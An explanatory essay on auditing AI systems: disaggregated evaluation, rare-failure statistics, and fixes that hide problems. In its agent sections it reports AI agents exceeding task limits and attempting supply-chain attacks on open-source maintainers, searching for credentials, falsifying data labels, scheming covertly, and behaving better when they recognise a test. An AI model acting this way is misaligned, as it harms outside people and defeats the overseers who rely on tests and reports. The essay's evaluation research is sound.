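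A real case of drift caused by a model's predictions would be difficult to find because data drift for many reasons. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024), Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues knew of no dataset in which anyone had detected it. Their method temporarily replaces the model's predictions with an arbitrary pattern, reverses the pattern at intervals, and checks whether the incoming cases follow it. In tests on artificial data with no such drift, the method raised a false alarm up to 20% of the time. It also requires an operator to give some people arbitrary predictions, which might be acceptable for film recommendations but not for bail or medical care.

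## Test sets split by group, and the search for rare failures

In the manipulation experiments of Williams and colleagues, a model could exploit the 2% of users who were susceptible and still look well behaved on average. Buolamwini and Gebru had encountered the same problem with averages when they tested commercial gender classifiers. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A and 86.2% of Adience, two existing sets of test faces, so a program could do badly on darker faces and still score well on either set.

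### How Gender Shades found the gap

Buolamwini and Gebru built a test set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose three African countries (Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa) and three European ones (Finland, Iceland and Sweden) to roughly balance the set by gender and skin type. They labelled each face on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to sort skin into six types, then grouped the types into lighter and darker. Skin type suited this better than race because people of the same race can look very different and countries define races differently.

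The researchers then ran the photographs through gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++. Error rates were highest for darker-skinned women, reaching 34.7%, while no classifier got more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men wrong. Each figure is the highest among the three classifiers, so the two may come from different products. A later audit tested the same companies again.

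Suppose a single program had an error rate of 34.7% on darker-skinned women and 0.8% on lighter-skinned men, and a vendor tested it on a set with 2% of the first group and 98% of the second. The overall error rate would be 0.02 × 34.7% + 0.98 × 0.8%, or about 1.5%, and the vendor could truthfully advertise 98.5% accuracy. Eliminating every error on the women would raise that figure only to 99.2%, so a developer trying to improve the average would have little reason to work on those errors first.

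### Choosing and crossing the groups

The remedy is disaggregated evaluation, which reports performance separately for each group. Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, call this conceptually simple but warn that the design choices affect the results. Some choices also affect people, including those whose data the auditor uses. For example, to test a system properly on darker-skinned women, someone has to collect and label more photographs of them.

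An auditor has to decide which groups to compare and whether to combine categories such as gender and skin type. Suppose that, among four groups of equal size, the error rate is 34% for darker-skinned women and 2% for each of the others. Splitting by gender alone gives 18% for women and 2% for men, and splitting by skin type alone gives 18% for darker faces and 2% for lighter ones. Both splits reveal a problem, but they understate the worst error rate by almost half, and neither shows that darker-skinned men and lighter-skinned women both have an error rate of only 2%.

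Splitting a test set by several traits at once also makes each group smaller. Two genders, six skin types and five age bands make 60 groups, so a benchmark of 1,270 faces would average about 21 faces per group. An error rate of 34.7% measured in a group of 300 has a 95% margin of error of about five percentage points either way, compared with about 20 points in a group of 21.

Testing sixty groups also creates many chances for a false alarm. If the program performed equally well on all of them and the auditor tested each at the usual 5% level, about three would look unusual by chance. The standard precaution, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, but it makes real gaps in small groups harder to detect. An auditor who can collect more data may do better to retest the groups that looked unusual on new cases.

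The gap in Gender Shades was so large that none of this threatens the conclusion. Differences between language models are often smaller. The Decoder reported tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which five models tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. GPT-5.5 tried to cheat in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. If each had about 475 runs, as GPT-5.4 did, chance could easily explain that difference.

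### Groups that nobody labelled

Auditors can split test results only by attributes that were recorded. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) describes failures in groups that have no label. A scan labelled "lung cancer" may show a solid tumour or a subsolid one, in the centre of the lung or at its edge. A network can be good at finding some of these and poor at finding others, but the test set labels them all "lung cancer". The study found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets.

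Suppose 80% of the patients with a collapsed lung in a set of X-rays already have a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. A network that has learned to spot the tube might detect 95% of those patients and only 60% of the rest. It would detect 88% overall but do worst on the untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. Splitting the results by age, sex and race might not show this.

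The study used three techniques to look for hidden groups:

- Schema completion adds the missing labels, so that the auditor can compare the finer categories directly.
- Error auditing starts from the network's mistakes and looks for something they have in common.
- Algorithmic measurement uses software to sort the cases into clusters without labels, and then checks whether the error rate differs between clusters.

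The last of these takes the least work, but it can miss some causes of error. Researchers often cluster cases by the network's internal representation of them. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training encourages a network to ignore irrelevant variation, such as differences in how a hospital took the image. If such a difference causes the errors, the representation may no longer contain enough information about it to form a cluster.

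Training methods that protect the worst-off group have the same problem. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that these methods typically assume the groups are already known or can be approximated, and that the failures doctors care about do not always correspond to the data developers have.

### Slices of an agent's work

For a frontier system, the useful groups to compare are often kinds of work rather than kinds of people. An auditor can split results by task, available tools, language and permissions. For example, an AISI benchmark tests whether systems disclose that they are AI when asked, in five languages and in both text and speech.

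Agents' permissions turned out to matter in July 2026, in tests described in AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to solve a security challenge. It had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity, to see the most that the models could do. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. The most serious was an attempt to get malicious code into a public open-source project, which a human maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm from these actions.

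| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

(The nine runs for Mythos 5 and the 44 for the other models follow by subtraction from AISI's counts.)

The overall rate of 8% does not describe any of the models well. Even the rates for individual models need caution, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 unsanctioned actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the challenge appear impossible to solve without exceeding the task. AISI said that this did not fully explain the behaviour, since some agents acted the same way even when they had the instructions they needed.

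AISI then built a safer test of the same behaviour. For *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 100 scenarios. Each was a hard security challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be available by accident. Other language models simulated everything the agent could reach, so its actions had no effect outside the test. The researchers ran each scenario five times, again without the cyber filters.

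GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to software outside its task in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5, which faced fewer scenarios, never did. Some runs hit their limit before the agent made such an attempt, so longer runs might have given higher rates.

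Five runs of one scenario are less informative than one run each of five different scenarios. But even if every repeat had given the same result as the first run, leaving about 90 independent results for each model, the margin of error on the 23-point gap between Astra and Sol would be only about 11 points. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the gap in these scenarios, although the gap might be different in others.

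The wording of the permissions made a large difference. On the ten scenarios that had most often produced the behaviour in early testing, Astra attacked something outside its task in 26 of 50 runs. After Souly and colleagues added a line saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports on what was apparently an earlier round of AISI's tests, where the figures were 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not address internet use and 2 of 500 when they prohibited it. The first rate, about 12%, is less than half of the later 29.2%. An agent's failure rate depends on both the model and the scenarios, so quoting it for the model alone is misleading.

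OpenAI's test results seem to contradict AISI's, but both could be right if Astra behaves better than Sol across ordinary work and worse in a narrow set of difficult security tasks. OpenAI reported that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. In a simulation based on some 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for more serious misaligned behaviour and Sol 73, according to Gooding, but Astra was caught searching for credentials more often. The overall rate would then hide Astra's failures on the difficult tasks, just as overall accuracy hid higher error rates for some groups of faces in Gender Shades.

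Auditors could also easily overlook the difference between asking a model about an action and letting it act. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the July incident in simulation and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. When asked directly, Mythos 5 increasingly said that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When left to continue the task, it attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. An explicit instruction not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in that experiment frequently attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said it would cause harm, so a test made up only of questions would have made all six look much safer than they were.

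These evaluations still depend on knowing what to look for. AISI based its scenarios on incidents that had already happened, and it described finding new kinds of failure as an open problem. Hidden stratification causes the same difficulty with X-rays, but a radiologist can review the images the network got wrong. Evaluators can't review an agent's errors this way if nobody has recognised them as failures.

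### What a clean test rules out

Suppose an agent fails with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0, and for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. So *p* is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

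| Runs with no failure | Failure rates ruled out | Failures per day still possible at a million runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | above 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | above 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | above 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | above 0.001% | 10 |

At a million runs a day, a failure that happens once in 100,000 runs would happen about ten times a day. A test of 300 runs has a 0.3% chance of catching it.

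Tests by Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for deception in AI models, show how much the number of runs can matter. Gooding reports that in one simulated research task, Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 further runs that included an explanation of the harm bad data could cause, which by the rule of three excludes rates above 0.015%. That is a strong result for one task, but it still allows for up to 150 failures a day at a million runs a day.

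The rule also requires the runs to be independent. If 300 clean runs consist of 60 scenarios, each run five times, and the repeats always turn out the same way, the test has only 60 independent results and the bound rises from 1% to 5%.

Long agent tasks make large samples expensive. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) covers a later capability test in which GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429 to break into a well-defended simulated network. At that price, 300 runs would cost almost $130,000 and cover only one slice. Ten kinds of task, five sets of tools, five languages and four levels of permission make 1,000 slices. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra needed only $168 a run, but the old version's results may not apply to it. AISI has released a tool that reduces the expense somewhat by running more tests where the estimate is uncertain and stopping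 where it is precise enough.

A developer can also search the records of its models' past work. After several of its models reached the open internet during security evaluations, Anthropic scanned stored transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Such a search covers far more behaviour than any set of purpose-built tests could, but it can miss incidents. Finding all four known cases is statistically compatible with a method that detects only about half of all such incidents. All four occurred in evaluations built by the same outside partner, a subset that few people would have thought to check in advance.

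### Forecasting failures from a small sample

The rule of three uses only whether each run failed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information by estimating how likely each query is to produce a failure, which it calls the query's elicitation probability. For a dangerous request that a model almost always refuses, this might be 1 in 10,000. Researchers can estimate it by asking the same question many times or, for one particular answer, by calculating it from the probability the model gives to each successive piece of text.

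Most of the risk comes from a few queries with unusually high probabilities, so the method predicts how high the worst ones will go as the number of queries grows. It has three steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of every query in the test sample.
2. Convert each one to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log(1/*n*) = *a*ψ + *b*, where 1/*n* is the share of queries that score at least ψ. Extend the line to larger values of *n*.

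The straight line comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics used, for example, to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. In many kinds of data, the highest values follow a predictable pattern even when the rest do not.

Suppose, for example, that in a sample of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 100 million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1 in 10,000. The number of zeros halves, from eight to four, as the queries become ten times rarer. On the fitted line, it halves again with each further tenfold increase in rarity.

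| Share of queries | Elicitation probability at least | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

A developer who asked each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no failure. But among 100,000 queries of the same kind, the worst one is forecast to cause a failure about one in every ten times it is asked.

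Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the method on Claude models with requests for information about dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sample sizes and models they tried. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were very far off. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the top ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Before a release, underestimating the risk is more dangerous than overestimating it.

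They also forecast misaligned choices, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, by giving a model many standing instructions and two-option questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by five percentage points on average. The average error rose to 14 points in the cases that matter most, where nothing in the small sample had made the misaligned option the more likely choice. The researchers note that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does in open-ended work, and the later Mythos 5 experiments are a good reason to take that seriously.

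The largest forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many queries as the sample, while companies' models process billions of queries a day. Extrapolating that far may work, but nobody has checked such forecasts against actual results. The method would also be hard to apply to agents, because estimating a probability by repetition took at least 100 attempts per query in the paper's experiments. Repeating 1,000 agent tasks 100 times would require 100,000 runs.

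The method also assumes that the test queries and the real ones come from the same distribution. Attackers who adapt to a model's defences break that assumption, and so do users who find new uses for it. A model that recognises a test and behaves differently is a worse problem, because the test then measures behaviour that users will never see, and running it more times doesn't remove the error. The error could go in either direction. Souly and colleagues thought that Astra's awareness of being in a simulation might have caused some of its attacks, in which case 29.2% overstates the rate in real use. Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 did not attack in the replayed incident, but Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that it improved partly because it noticed more often that someone might be testing its alignment.

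## Before-and-after tests of fixes that hide a problem

A failure rate can fall after a fix while the fault remains. The developer may have blocked the symptom or tuned the system to do well on one measure. A capable model may also behave better only when it recognises a test, as Opus 5.5 perhaps did in AISI's replay of the July incident. The bias cases include examples of the first two, but none of a system that recognised it was being tested.

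### The missing gorillas in Google Photos

When Google removed the "gorilla" label from its Photos app in 2015, it said it was working on longer-term fixes. Wired's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) reported a test of the app on 40,000 images. The app found pandas and poodles but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". It could find baboons and orangutans, and capuchin monkeys if the search left out the word "monkey". Google confirmed that it had blocked the four terms.

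Five years later, *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (The New York Times, 2023) reported that, in a test with 44 images, Google's app no longer returned baboons or orangutans either. Apple's app had much the same gap. Its only result for "gorilla" was a picture of Gorilla Tape, because the word appeared in the photo. A Google spokesman said the benefit of labelling monkeys and apes "does not outweigh the risk of harm."

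Two former Google employees told the newspaper that the original training data had contained too few photos of Black people, which blocking a label does not fix. Google said it had since diversified its image data, and Vicente Ordóñez, a computer vision researcher, speculated that the company could now tell primates from people. Google Lens, the company's image-search tool, provides some support for this. When the reporters showed it a gorilla, it gave no name but returned photos of other gorillas. But the original mistake was mislabeling people, and with the labels switched off, nobody outside Google can check whether Photos would still make it.

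Related faults appeared in other Google products. Years after the Photos incident, a Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals during internal testing, according to a person who worked at Google at the time. Google fixed the fault before users had access. AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* recounts that in 2020 one of Google's image-labelling services tagged a dark-skinned hand holding an infrared thermometer as "gun".

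There is still a good case for the block. Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team after the incident, supported removing the gorilla label "at least for a while". Few people need to search for gorillas, and with billions of users, even a one-in-a-billion mistake will happen to somebody. By the rule of three, Google would need about three billion error-free trials to rule out an error rate above one in a billion. No test set is that large, so a block may be the only practical guarantee against this insult. The block misleads people only if they take the absence of gorilla labels as evidence that the software recognises dark-skinned people well.

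### Removing gender from word embeddings

Bolukbasi and colleagues tried to change the system itself. In a word embedding, subtracting the list of numbers, or vector, for "she" from the vector for "he" gives a direction that roughly corresponds to gender. They measured the bias of a word *w* by its projection on that direction:

bias(*w*) = *w* · (he − she)

To debias a word such as "nurse", which has no gender by definition, the method subtracts the part of its vector that lies along the gender direction, estimated from ten pairs of gendered words. It also makes such words equally close to both members of pairs like "grandmother" and "grandfather". The measured bias then necessarily falls to zero, because the method removes exactly what the bias formula measures.

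Suppose each word were a vector of length 1 with only three numbers, the first of which stood for gender and was negative for female. Debiasing sets the first number to zero and rescales the vector to length 1.

| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| receptionist | (−0.6, 0.77, 0.22) | (0, 0.96, 0.28) |
| captain | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | (0, 0, 1) |

The fix barely changes the similarity of "nurse" to "receptionist", which goes from 0.97 to 0.96 on a scale where 1 means identical. The similarity of "nurse" to "captain" rises only from −0.36 to 0. None of the words leans towards "he" or "she" any more, but the stereotypically female jobs are still next to each other.

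In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) looked for this pattern in two real embeddings. One was the embedding that Bolukbasi and colleagues had debiased. The other was GN-GloVe, whose developers trained it to collect gender information in a single number that users could drop. In one experiment, Gonen and Goldberg used a program to sort the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words into two clusters without labels. In another, they trained a classifier on 1,000 biased words and used it to predict the original bias of 4,000 others. Random guessing would be right half the time.

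| Test | Bolukbasi embedding, before | After | GloVe, standard training | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match the original gender bias | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Correct guesses by the classifier | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

The debiasing had therefore removed only a small part of the information. Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the gender direction is a good indicator of bias but does not determine it. Bolukbasi and colleagues mentioned this "indirect bias" in a longer version of their paper but did not measure how much of it remained after debiasing.

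Gonen and Goldberg's results show that a score of zero on the projection measure does not prove neutrality. The fix targeted that measure, so the score could hardly have been anything else. The information that can still be recovered does no harm, however, unless something uses it. Gonen and Goldberg give the example of a résumé classifier that learns from biased decisions and picks up words associated with men. They did not build one, so their figures show that such a classifier could discriminate, but not how much it would.

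### Human feedback and dialect

Language models have a similar gap between what developers correct and what remains. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's stated views of African Americans with its judgements of people who write in African American English. The researchers used pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in this dialect and one in standard American English, along with unpaired tweets in both. They put each tweet into a prompt that did not mention race, such as "a person who says … tends to be", and measured how likely the model was to continue with "intelligent", "lazy" or another adjective.

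The before-and-after comparison used GPT-3 and its successor GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback. The table gives the average favourability of the models' top adjectives, on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| What prompted the adjectives | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A direct mention of African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Text in African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

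The improvement in the first row is statistically significant, but the change in the second is not (p = 0.6). Each figure comes from only nine prompts, so the test could have missed a small improvement in the dialect judgements, but not one close in size to the improvement in the first row.

The dialect associations also affected decisions. In hypothetical trials where a single text by the defendant was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. Courts don't decide cases this way, so the experiment shows that dialect can sway a model's verdict but doesn't measure how large the effect would be in practice.

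Hofmann and colleagues point out that common human-feedback datasets had no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. On this account, the training corrected only the behaviour it covered, and there is no need to suppose that the model was hiding anything.

The models in that study are now old. Later work has found the same kind of bias, though not yet in the strongest current systems. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) added Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin and found covert bias by both race and dialect prestige in housing-related judgements. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B on 2,019 pairs of tweets. The models rated each tweet for 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness.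 Bias was larger when they rated the paired tweets together than when they rated them separately, although other versions of Llama did not consistently follow this pattern for unlabelled tweets.

Kondapally and colleagues also tried a repair, training a model to give each tweet in African American English the score that its standard English version had received. This reduced the gap for some traits when the model rated tweets one at a time, which was how the researchers had obtained the training scores. The gains did not hold consistently when the model compared two tweets side by side. An employer who ranks applicants against each other would be making this kind of comparison, for which the repair was less reliable.

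### Anti-bias instructions in hiring

An employer who rents a commercial model usually can't retrain it, so the easiest fix is to tell it not to discriminate. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested four such instructions, from a short reminder about discrimination law to a detailed statement of fair-hiring principles. They gave models the same résumés under names that suggested different races and genders, and asked the models which candidates to interview.

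In a simple version of the task, the instructions kept racial gaps in interview rates close to zero, as earlier studies had found. Karvonen and Marks then left the instructions in place and added the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, as a real employer might. With details from Meta, racial gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points appeared for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11.

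All the gaps favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The researchers suspected that the diversity language in Meta's description was causing the bias, but the bias remained when they deleted it. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when another instruction told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer could hardly have predicted these results from the simple test.

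Reading the models' reasoning did not help either. In one condition, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic signal changed. Its written reasoning for those résumés never mentioned race or gender, and contained only ordinary comments about experience and skills.

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 60 Japanese-format résumés with 12 pairs of male and female names. Candidates with female names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. An instruction in Japanese to ignore names and gender made no meaningful difference overall. The gap shrank slightly in some models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but grew in Llama 3.3.

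Deleting the names removed nearly all of the gap. This is a more convincing fix because it takes away the information the models were using, although GPT-4o then refused 42% of the requests. It also works only if the rest of the résumé doesn't reveal the same information. In Karvonen and Marks' experiments, models favoured anonymous candidates who belonged to an alumni network at Howard University or Morehouse College, both historically Black institutions, over those with links to Georgetown or Emory.

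### Repairs that held

Some models pass without special instructions. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested each of 14 models on 24,024 pairs of fictitious candidates, identical except for names that suggested their race. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, chose white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than Black-sounding ones. All the later models either favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points, or had no significant gap. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had a racial gap of 0.14 points and a gender gap of 0.11, neither distinguishable from zero.

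GPT-5.4-mini's result may reflect a real repair. Training may have first overcorrected and then moved towards neutrality, though the study observed only the results, not the training. The prompts gave the employer's name and location and asked for only a yes or no. They didn't describe the employer's culture or demand the top 10%. Other models passed a simple test but failed a more detailed one, so GPT-5.4-mini needs to be tested under the more detailed conditions too.

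The best evidence of a fix that held under new conditions comes from Karvonen and Marks' second experiment, in which they edited the models' internal activations. The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on artificial examples that differ by race or gender, and average its activations for each group in every layer.
2. Subtract one average from the other, scale the result and shorten it to length 1. This gives a direction *u* for race or gender.
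3. Find *b*, the midpoint between the two groups along that direction.
4. During use, replace each activation *v* with *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*, which moves it to the midpoint.

This edit is close to what Bolukbasi and colleagues did to word embeddings, with disappointing results, but the researchers judged its success differently. Checking whether the activations still pointed along *u* would have been pointless, so they counted interview decisions on real résumés, with company details that had played no part in finding *u*. The gaps were usually below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked when college affiliations indicated race, although the researchers had derived it from examples that used names and other explicit signals.

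Some information about race may well survive in the edited activations, as gender did in the embeddings, but nobody in this experiment trained a classifier to look for it. An employer needs decisions that do not depend on race, and interview rates are better evidence of that than a classifier's success. The edit also reduced some general ability, lowering scores on a standard knowledge test by less than half a point for two models, but by 1.1 and 3.7 points for two versions of Gemma-3. It requires white-box access, which customers of closed models do not have.

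The relabelled health-care program belongs with these repairs, although its improvement was on stored records and the hiring results come from simulated applications.

### Anti-scheming training and evaluation awareness

Scheming means that a model pursues a misaligned goal while hiding it. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested a fix for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to reason from written principles against such behaviour before acting, then used 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks.

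Covert actions on unfamiliar tasks fell about thirtyfold, from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The training had therefore done more than teach the models to pass one test. But some covert actions remained, and the researchers found more misbehaviour when they searched for it specifically.

The harder problem was that the models often wrote in their reasoning that somebody might be evaluating them. The researchers altered this awareness and found that the models acted covertly less often when aware of a test than when unaware. They therefore could not rule out that awareness accounted for part of the improvement.

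An example with invented numbers shows how misleading this could be. Suppose a model acts covertly in 10% of runs when it does not recognise a test, and never when it does. Before training it recognises 20% of tests, so the measured rate is 0.8 × 10%, or 8%. If training only raises recognition to 90%, the measured rate falls to 0.1 × 10%, or 1%. That would look like an eightfold improvement, although the model would behave exactly as before whenever it thought its actions were real. The actual training may have changed much more than recognition, but we cannot tell how much from the measured rates alone.

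The hiring models also behaved better in a simple test than in a realistic one, but the company details added to the realistic test are enough to explain the difference. Karvonen and Marks did not report that the models had recognised either version as a test. COMPAS, the health-care program and the word embeddings could not recognise tests. A company could have given auditors a different version of its software, but that would have been deception by people.

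A model may also learn to hide misconduct from a monitor if its developers train it to avoid being caught.

### Telling a repair from a disguise

The most useful check is to run the old and new versions side by side on a test that nobody used to design the fix. Gonen and Goldberg's figure of 92.5% shows how little debiasing changed only when it is compared with the 99.9% that the same clustering reached beforehand. Outsiders can make this comparison only if the company keeps the earlier version available.

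The other conditions to change in the test depend on how the fix might be failing. Google could switch its blocked labels back on in a private trial and count how often the software applies them to photos of people, especially dark-skinned people in poor light. To test an anti-bias instruction, an auditor should vary the employer, the wording and the number of places available, and count decisions instead of reading explanations. If the gap between groups stays small across these variations, the developer has reasonable evidence that the instruction fixed the bias for that kind of decision.

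To account for evaluation awareness, researchers can separate the runs in which a model mentions a possible test from those in which it does not, and check whether misconduct has fallen in the second group. In the invented example, the misconduct rate in that group would still be 10%. This method works only if the model mentions the tests it recognises, which it may not do. Records of ordinary use avoid part of this problem because the work is real, though a model may still mistake real work for a test.

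## How companies have responded to outside audits

Outsiders could not check whether Google's photo software had improved after 2015, but they could retest the face classifiers from Gender Shades, which the companies sold to any developer who signed up. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the three companies' newer classifiers on the same photographs of politicians in August 2018, fifteen months after the first test. It also tested two companies that Gender Shades had not named, Amazon and Kairos.

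| Company | Error on darker-skinned women, May 2017 | August 2018 | Overall error, May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5% | 4.1% | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | not tested | 8.7% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | not tested | 6.6% |

All three named companies improved most on the group they had served worst. Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named, had error rates in 2018 similar to those of the named companies in 2017, which suggests that public naming led the three to improve.

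"Actionable Auditing" can't establish whether the companies named in "Gender Shades" improved more than Amazon and Kairos, because nobody had tested those two in 2017. If Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women had been 50% then, it would have fallen by about 19 points, as much as Microsoft's did. Amazon and Kairos were also not a random sample. Raji and Buolamwini chose Amazon because police used its software, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to "Gender Shades", which means the publicity had reached Kairos too.

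Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies their results privately on 19 December 2017, and the press named the companies on 9 February 2018. IBM released its new version about two weeks later, so it had probably done much of the work before the public knew. But it knew that publication was coming, and private notice with a deadline may have mattered as much as the press coverage.

IBM ran its own copy of the test and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, where Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers its software gave with at least 99% confidence.

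### Amazon's objections

Amazon complained that the audit had used an outdated version of its software and ignored its advice that police use a 99% confidence threshold. However, the audit tested what Amazon was selling in August 2018, and customers were free to ignore the advice. Amazon also said that guessing gender is a different task from matching a face to an identity. That is a fair point about what the audit measured, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) then tested 189 face-matching algorithms. NIST found that false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. Amazon had not submitted its software to that test.

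In June 2020, during nationwide protests over racism and policing, Amazon suspended police use of its facial recognition software for a year and IBM left the market. The audit had given campaigners evidence, but the protests make it impossible to say how much the audit influenced the companies' decisions.

### A cooperative manufacturer and a defensive one

Unlike Amazon, the maker of the health-care program confirmed the bias and worked with the researchers to reduce it. The article in *Science* did not name the company, but the press soon identified it as Optum. The researchers had also offered an explanation for the bias and a possible fix, which are easier to act on than an error rate alone.

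Epic, which sells electronic record systems to hospitals, was more defensive. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted a model in its software that warned staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with little independent evidence of how well it worked. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's medical centre. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of them, and the model flagged 843 of those cases, a sensitivity of 33%. It raised 6,971 alerts in total, so about seven in eight were false.

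Epic replied that the researchers had not tuned the model to the hospital, as customers were supposed to. In 2022, however, the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. Hospitals now had to train it on their own patients' data before using it, and it relied less on doctors' orders for antibiotics, which are a poor early warning because a doctor who orders them already suspects an infection.

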